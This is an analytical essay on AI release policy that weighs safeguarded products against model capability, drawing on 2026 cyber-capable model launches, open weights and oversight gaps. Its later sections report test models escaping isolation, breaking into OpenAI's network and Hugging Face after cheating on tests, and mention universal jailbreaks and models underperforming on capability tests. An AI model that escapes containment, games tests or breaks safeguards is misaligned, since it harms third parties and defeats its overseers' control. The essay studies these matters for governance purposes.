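The analogy is a good reply to the claim that a dangerous ability alone rules out a release. Governments routinely permit dangerous goods under controls, and they have evidence that some of those controls reduce harm. The analogy gives much less support to the claim that a particular AI product is safe. More than half of the drug controls that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed were ineffective, though the officials who introduced them presumably expected them to work.

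Regulation of dual-use goods also relies on people other than the seller. Under the European Union's rules, public authorities issue licences, inspectors can demand sales records, and governments must set penalties that deter violations. A shop can't raise its own concentration limit because a competitor sells something stronger, whereas OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements in a comparable situation, under certain conditions. A developer who uses the comparison to defend a release should therefore accept similar outside supervision.

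The drug evidence is most useful for predicting how long product safeguards will matter. A few companies make the most capable AI models, much as supply was concentrated in 1995, so controls have a good chance of reducing harm. Open-weight models follow some months behind and could give attackers an alternative source, as Mexican imports did for methamphetamine users. Safeguards will most likely reduce misuse, but the reduction will shrink as alternatives improve unless governments use the time to strengthen other defences. Gronvall similarly considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it began in nature or in a laboratory.

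## What is lost when a capable model is withheld?

Before the European Union limits the sale of a chemical, it considers what the public would lose. A company that judges only what its model can do doesn't consider that loss. If it withholds the model because an attacker could use it, everyone else loses the model too. The *opportunity cost* of withholding the model is what those people would have gained from it.

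Withholding a model's dangerous abilities often means losing useful ones, because they are the same abilities. Protecting software and breaking into it both require finding its flaws. Security teams even write working exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Developers would therefore struggle to build an excellent programming model that can't help hackers.

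### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

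One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers have fixed both.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

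Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier had warned in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that nobody could judge the model's showcase examples without knowing how often it raised false alarms. The May update partly addressed this. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flagged flaws and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

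Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May, it knew that 75 had been fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster because they were mostly fixing their own code, while open-source fixes depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

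The loss from withholding a model like this therefore depends on who goes without it. A company with engineers ready to fix its own code loses a lot, while an overloaded volunteer loses much less because more reports would only lengthen the queue.

### Who went without

Project Glasswing's first partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in those industries. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber abilities. The programme's roughly 200 organisations were at most about one in a thousand of them.

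Banks were among those left waiting for access to Mythos. The risk managers' association GARP (2026) quotes the US Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that banks of all sizes were concerned about access. According to the governor of the Bank of England, British banks had still not sorted out access at the end of May.

The market research firm ABI Research noted that the programme had largely excluded the European Union. According to Przybylowicz's newsletter article *Claude Mythos*, nearly all the named partners were American companies, and French and German public bodies objected that this distorted markets or threatened their countries' sovereignty. The June expansion reached organisations in at least seven EU countries, including France and Germany, according to ComplexDiscovery.

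People with no interest in security also lost something, because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model. The public waited nine weeks for comparable abilities, until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Early results from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, give an idea of what people missed. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which it said would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of the company's own drug design work about ten times faster. The seller chose these favourable examples, but neither involves hacking.

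### The defender's window

Anthropic argued for Glasswing on the grounds that temporarily restricting a model can be better than releasing it publicly at once or never releasing it. In June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If defenders get such a model first, they can fix flaws before most attackers have the means to find them. This head start is the *defender's window*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* applies the same idea by giving governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early access to Google's models.

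The argument works only if defenders use the time to fix flaws as well as find them. Companies that own their code, such as Mozilla, seem to have done so. The public record for open-source software is less encouraging:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

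The May figures come from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard posted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). Both sets cover flaws of every severity, found with several Claude models. Anthropic said in May that the number of patches was low partly because many maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. That explanation no longer applies to the early cases. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws disclosed by 22 May, about three fifths of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share of unpatched flaws may be lower, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

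A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic acknowledges that the period when flaws are found quickly but fixed slowly carries its own risks. So giving defenders longer to fix flaws helps if they lack time, but if they lack people, they also need money and staff.

The period without a general release ended sooner than Anthropic's statements had suggested. On 2 June, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, it released Fable 5 after deciding that its new classifiers were good enough. Vetted users can still get access with fewer restrictions. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of such access, and Glasswing's members are moving into the level called Specialized Access.

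### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but allowed only its own teams and members of the Fairwind programme to use it. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that the programme had more than 650 member organisations, which received a version without the cyber guardrails. Members must limit access to their security staff and use protections such as multi-factor authentication, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

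Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that abilities at this level required "a phased approach". Google was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, was voluntarily giving the US government early access, and wanted feedback from testers before a wider release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

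The ability that makes a model useful usually also makes it dangerous, and this was true of Gemini 4 Argon. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Hospitals need someone to find that flaw before a criminal with a similar model does.

The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general availability in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers, businesses, and paid subscribers to Google AI Pro or Ultra can now use the model. Google also said it was adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind. In tests by outside experts, attackers got the model to help with less than 1% of the biological sub-tasks they tried, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

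Most customers lost little by waiting thirteen days, but Google did not have to wait. Thousands of its employees were already using Argon in September, and its engineers had used the model's agents to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across its data centres. A company that withholds a model from the public can keep much of the benefit for itself, so it may feel the loss less than its customers do.

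### Release with strict safeguards

A company can release a model instead of withholding it and accept that the safeguards will block some harmless work. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The 5% figure includes attempts at misuse as well as harmless requests, so the share of harmless sessions affected may be lower. But a few people can lose far more than the average user. Suppose 3% of all sessions were about biology. Because Fable 5 passed most biology requests to a weaker model at launch, the average could stay below 5% even though biologists could hardly use the new model. Anthropic's later decision to loosen these safeguards suggests the company thought the first version had restricted biologists too much.

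OpenAI gave no comparable figure for Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company warned its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when a business has built Astra into its own software, the task stops. OpenAI also admitted that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems. This loss may be large, since in OpenAI's own tests the public version almost never wrote the exploits that defenders legitimately needed.

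Most users lose far less under this approach than if they had no access. The main losers are people whose honest work resembles an attack, and trusted access can restore much of what they lose if the company vets them quickly.

### An invented break-even calculation

Building safeguards takes time, so a developer has to decide whether they are worth a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company could release a model today without safeguards or spend two months building them first. The delay would cost the public $1 billion in lost benefit. Without safeguards, the product would add a 1% chance each year of a disaster that does $200 billion of damage.

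If *C* is the cost of the delay, *H* the damage from the disaster, and p₀ and p₁ its yearly probability without and with safeguards, the safeguards pay for themselves after

T = C / (H × (p₀ − p₁)) years

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the disaster | Falls from 1% to 0.3% | Falls from 1% to 0.8% |
| Expected damage avoided per year | $1.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
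| Time to recover the $1 billion | Under 9 months | 2.5 years |

This slightly undervalues the delay, because a product that isn't on sale can't be misused. Keeping the product off the market for two months avoids about $0.33 billion of expected damage. If we count that, the strong safeguards recover the rest of the cost within six months of release.

The calculation also leaves out the harmless work that safeguards block. A benefit of $1 billion every two months is $6 billion a year, so if the safeguards eliminate 5% of it, they cost $0.3 billion a year. With that cost included, the simple formula gives about 11 months for the strong safeguards to pay for themselves and ten years for the weak ones. Precise safeguards can therefore be worth a longer delay than crude ones, even if both stop the same number of attackers.

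By the same numbers, the product brings $6 billion a year in benefit and $0.6 billion in expected damage once the strong safeguards are ready. A company that still withheld it because of what the model could do without safeguards would give up ten times as much in benefit as it avoided in expected damage.

That conclusion depends on its inputs. If the damage were $20 billion instead of $200 billion, the strong safeguards would take about seven years to recover the cost of the delay. The company also could not tell from a few years without a disaster whether it had achieved 0.3% or 0.8%, so it would have to rely on tests of the product.

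### Who counts the benefits

Nearly all the figures for what these models achieve come from the companies that sell them, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to make the benefits look large. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier was glad that the project had found so many flaws, but he thought something was odd about the data and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked the public to trust it.

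Later events partly supported him. Garrity (2026), who tracks software flaws for the security firm VulnCheck, pointed out that Anthropic did not update its list of disclosed flaws from 22 May until late summer. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Outsiders can, however, check part of the benefit. Mozilla knows how many flaws it fixed, and a patch to an open-source project is public. Anthropic had a reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, since attackers could have used them. A claim that a model saved a company two months of work is much harder to check. A regulator could reasonably give full weight to benefits that someone else has confirmed and less to the rest. In the invented example, halving the benefit would halve the loss from the delay, so the strong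 safeguards would make up for that loss in a little over four months.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Adding up everyone's gains and losses from releasing a model hides the fact that some people gain while others lose. For example, a patient whose hospital loses its records to hackers never agreed to bear that risk so that programmers elsewhere could work faster.

Withholding a model also puts people at risk without their consent. If a hospital can't get a model that would have found a flaw in its software, its patients bear that risk without being asked. Releasing and withholding are not quite equal, because many people think it is worse to contribute to a harm than to fail to prevent one. But no company could ask everyone affected by either decision. Governments face the same problem with dangerous chemicals, and they have public authorities set the rules. Lack of consent is therefore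 a better reason for public oversight, and for making developers pay compensation when their products contribute to harm, than for withholding every dangerous model.

### Harms too large to trade

The calculation treats a 0.3% yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster as equal to a certain loss of $600 million a year. Many people would reject that if the disaster were a pandemic. They might say that no amount of convenience can make up for a risk of mass death, especially since a society may never recover from some disasters and so could not average its losses over many years.

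The same method would give a different answer if the harm were large enough. If the damage were $2 trillion, a 0.3% chance of it would have an expected cost of $6 billion a year, equal to the product's entire benefit.

One reply is to set a ceiling on risk first and weigh harms against benefits only for products below it, so that a product above it would be withheld however useful it was. This seems the better way to handle biological risks, but it needs a number, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published one. Refusing to accept any risk in exchange for benefits doesn't avoid the problem, because withholding a model that could help prevent a major attack can also contribute to very large harms. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

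### When rivals offer something similar

Customers lose little by waiting for this model if they can already buy a comparable one elsewhere. If a rival's product gives them 80% of the benefit, the two-month delay in the invented example costs $0.2 billion instead of $1 billion, which weakens the argument that the company has to hurry.

But the rival's product may also affect the harm that safeguards can prevent:

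- If the rival has strong safeguards, attackers gain little from it. The company's own safeguards still save $1.4 billion a year and recover the cost of the delay in under two months.
- If attackers can get 80% of the harmful help from the rival, the saving falls to $0.28 billion a year. The payback time is again just under nine months, because the cost and the saving have shrunk by the same proportion.
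- If the rival has no safeguards and is just as useful to attackers, the company's safeguards save almost nothing, and even a cheap delay is wasted.

Competition also affects how companies weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Google released Argon to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). If a company in that position counts only the risk its model adds, because attackers could use a rival's model, it has to count only the added benefit too, because most of its customers could also use a rival's. It may be tempted to count the whole benefit instead.

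## When is the product the wrong thing to judge?

A company can weigh a product's benefits against its residual risk only if the risk comes from the product. That depends on several conditions, each of which sometimes fails. Attackers must have no other way to reach the model, and the harm they plan must take many requests over days or weeks. The safeguards must stop skilled attackers as well as average ones. The danger must begin with the release, and whoever assesses the safeguards must be candid and well informed.

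### Open and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use the model without the product. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) explains that the developer then has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The main protection left is whatever the developer did to the model itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has measured how much protection this can provide.

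Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company saw its model get steadily better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

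Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. An AI agent had three attempts at each task to write an exploit that would let an attacker run their own code. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
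| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and a determined user could presumably train some of the lost skill back.

Moonshot says in its defence that it doesn't want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what the best models already have. By its account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. DeepSeek's score supports the first argument, since an attacker had another open model that did slightly better on the same test.

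The comparison with closed models is weaker because the public can't use all their capabilities. In OpenAI's tests, the public version of GPT-6 Astra almost never wrote an exploit, while the version for vetted defenders usually did. Those tests differ from Moonshot's, so the scores aren't comparable. But an open model can be less capable than a closed one and still give an anonymous attacker much more help.

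An open release therefore needs a test of the model itself before the weights are out. The British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran one on Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before its weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of exploit writing, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking as of June. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The leading US models did much better, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards.

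These results gave governments an estimate of the added risk while Moonshot could still change its plans. They went out of date when K3.1 Pro arrived three months later.

Theft has the same effect on a closed model, except that the developer may not know about it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out that even if extremists can't steal the weights, a more sophisticated thief could. The weights might then spread because the thief sells them, publishes them or stores them carelessly.

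A developer can estimate the risk of theft separately and add it to the product's risk. In the earlier invented example, attackers had 0.47 extra successes a year with the safeguarded product and 1.27 with the unsafeguarded version. If there is a 10% chance that all of them have stolen weights, the expected figure rises to 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.27 = 0.55. A product that passed a limit of 0.5 now fails it, as it would with any chance of theft above about 4%. Judging the product is still reasonable for a closed model, but only with good evidence about security, which the companies that first relied on safeguards in 2025 mostly did not publish.

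Once copies of a model circulate, other people's decisions also matter. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. An assessment of one company's product covers only some of these mistakes.

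### Harm from a few answers

Some safeguards work only because attackers need time. Suppose a company bans attackers one day after their first forbidden answer, and an attacker can get five such answers a day. An attacker who needs 150 answers gets about 3% of them before the ban, but one who needs only three gets them all. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their uplift model is hard to apply to harms that require only a few answers.

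Bans still have some value even then, because a company can ban people for blocked requests as well as successful ones. An attacker whose first ten requests fail may lose the account before the eleventh succeeds. An attacker who does get an answer may also still fail to cause harm, because a software maker can patch the flaw that an exploit relies on, and a person with instructions for a weapon still has to find the materials.

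*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues, more optimistically, that people will notice misuse has become serious before it becomes catastrophic, and that companies can then stop offering their models widely. This is plausible for fraud and most cyberattacks, where small harms usually come first, but much less plausible for a pathogen that spreads between people, because the first misuse anyone notices could already be catastrophic.

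How many answers an attacker needs from a model depends partly on the kind of attack they choose. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, argues that many of the threats people expect from AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. If so, the most likely attackers may want help with something simple, which would take fewer requests than making a pathogen.

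A September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. Current policies give companies little reason to do so. Most bombings, for example, fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The AI's contribution may also be small if the attacker could find the same instructions elsewhere.

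For fast harms, a developer should count only safeguards that act before the answer reaches the user, such as identity checks, refusals, classifiers, and bans for failed attempts. Daily retraining and later account reviews protect against the next attacker, but they don't make the first success less likely.

### Attackers who can break the safeguards

Differences between attackers provide a strong argument for judging a release by the model's capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success with a safeguarded product, and five well-funded teams each have a 10% chance. The average chance of success is about 0.6%, but the five teams account for 0.5 of the 0.595 expected successes, or 84%. Perfect protection against novices would therefore remove only the other 16%.

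The AI Security Institute's testers have defeated the safeguards of every system they have tried. A universal jailbreak for the best-defended products might cost $14,000 or more, which would deter most novices, but a criminal group or a government could easily pay it. Whoever finds a jailbreak can also give or sell it to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

Safeguards are also easier to change than abilities. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards within three months of launch, and a company under commercial pressure could loosen its safeguards for worse reasons. Such changes don't add to the risk of weapons misuse if the model can't help with a weapon in the first place.

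One reply is that the people best able to break the safeguards often need the model least. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so it gains little from a model that only raises novices to a basic level. This reply holds for the lower biological thresholds, which concern people with only basic training. It fails for cybercrime, where skilled attackers gain a lot from automation, and at the higher thresholds, which a model crosses by helping or replacing experts.

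Another reply is that withholding a model gives only temporary protection. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking abilities soon. A company that withholds its model until nobody can break the safeguards might therefore wait until attackers have an alternative, leaving defenders without the model in the meantime.

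Whether to judge the product or the model depends on how much harm a single successful misuse could do. Product tests are a sound basis for release when the attackers are novices and the testers are clearly more capable than the attackers. A successful cyberattack can do great damage, but defenders can usually patch the flaw and recover, so releasing a model like Astra behind strong safeguards is at least defensible. For a model that could help experts create a pandemic, public access should depend on the capability test, because no company has yet shown that its safeguards would hold against well-resourced attackers. The company could still offer the model to vetted researchers if it showed that its vetting works and that outsiders can't take over the researchers' accounts.

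### Danger before release

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticises a common type of policy proposal in which a developer builds an AI, evaluates it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. This process suits cars, because a faulty brake line poses little threat to the public until the car is on the road. Korzekwa gives two reasons why it doesn't suit advanced AI.

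Tests of a finished AI are a poor guide to how it will behave later. In one example, programs that had evolved to sort images were actually measuring how long each image took to load, because the images came from two databases and one was slower. In another, simulated organisms came to respond differently under test conditions, which hid the trait the researcher was trying to remove. The similar danger for misuse is that a model does worse on capability tests than it could, so the developer gives it weaker safeguards than it needs.

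Korzekwa's second reason is that an AI can do harm during development by gaining influence outside its test environment. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had isolated the models from the internet, but they got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat on the tests were a main cause. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never intended to release. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

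An assessment of OpenAI's products would have missed this, because the research model was not part of any product. The company had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards to test the models' full ability. Judging a product well requires testing a version without safeguards, and during those tests the company has to rely on its internal security.

The best defence of judging the product is OpenAI's conclusion, in its technical report on the incident, that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is not evidence that customers could have caused the same harm through ChatGPT. OpenAI could also use this kind of detection during tests, since a monitor that alerts staff without interfering with the model would leave the results unchanged. OpenAI has since promised more monitoring, more isolated test environments and tighter control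 over who can access model weights.

The Hugging Face incident was not misuse, since no malicious user took part, so it provides little evidence about whether refusals and bans stop attackers. OpenAI first treated it mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

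But some of it does apply to misuse. A dishonest employee, or an intruder in the company's network, doesn't need a jailbreak if the company is already running an unsafeguarded version internally. Internal monitoring was also slow. The models regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an attack. A person misusing an internal model might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

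Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research had raised the general problem a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, which makes internal use a key source of both benefits and risks. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, wants safeguards to cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Disclosure would give officials some idea of how companies use models the public never sees, though it wouldn't prevent an incident by itself.

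Korzekwa accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside other rules. That seems right for misuse. A company can use tests of the product to decide whether to sell it, but it needs separate evidence that it can safely build, test and use the model.

### Companies that grade themselves

Companies mostly judge their own safeguards, and they profit from a favourable answer. Even an honest company can misjudge them because the people who decide don't know what their colleagues know. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw a model using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realise what the models had been doing,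 and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Reports of jailbreaks could get lost in the same way, and a board might then in good faith approve a safety case that omits them.

Outsiders can find things that a company has missed. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra itself refused almost no requests on one biological task. Companies can reasonably reply that they know their products best, and OpenAI did publish a long report on its own failure. They can also reasonably reply that a full public account of the safeguards would help attackers, but confidential access would let outsiders look for problems without publishing anything useful to attackers.

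How much outside investigators find depends on the terms they work under. After the Hugging Face incident, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. That statement is valuable because it helps readers judge whether redactions could have changed the result. Still, six days is very little time to examine events that began in May.

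METR has since also asked companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which AI agents misbehave, and asked that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers.

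A similar rule for misuse could apply when someone finds a universal jailbreak or causes serious harm with a product. Investigators would need the classifier logs and account records to find out which layer failed and how long the company took to notice. The main difficulty is privacy, because the records contain customers' conversations. Investigators could work on the company's premises and see only the accounts involved.

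Governments can demand access that companies might refuse to private researchers, but government review has its own transparency problems. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's review of new models as a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models were covered. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether officials judge the model or the product, or how much credit they give safeguards.

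The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments suggesting that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Incident reports help regulators check a company's earlier claims, but only after something has gone wrong.

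A company's own tests may be enough for a product that could do only limited harm. For a model above a danger threshold, outsiders should test both the complete product and its separate layers before release, and should be free to publish their conclusions. The table sets out what a developer needs to show for different kinds of release:

| Kind of release | Is it valid to judge the product? | What else must the developer show? |
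|---|---|---|
| Closed product, slow harms, novice attackers | Yes | The weights are secure, monitoring works, and outsiders have tested the safeguards |
| Closed product, harms that need only a few answers | Partly | The safeguards that act before an answer are strong enough without later bans and patches |
| Closed product, well-resourced attackers | Only if testers have similar skill and resources | A single success would not be catastrophic; otherwise, the model itself lacks the ability |
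| Trusted access | Partly | Vetting works, accounts are secure, and the company monitors use |
| Open weights | No | The model adds little risk even after users remove its safeguards |
| Internal testing and use | No | The company can contain the model, monitor it and control which staff have access |
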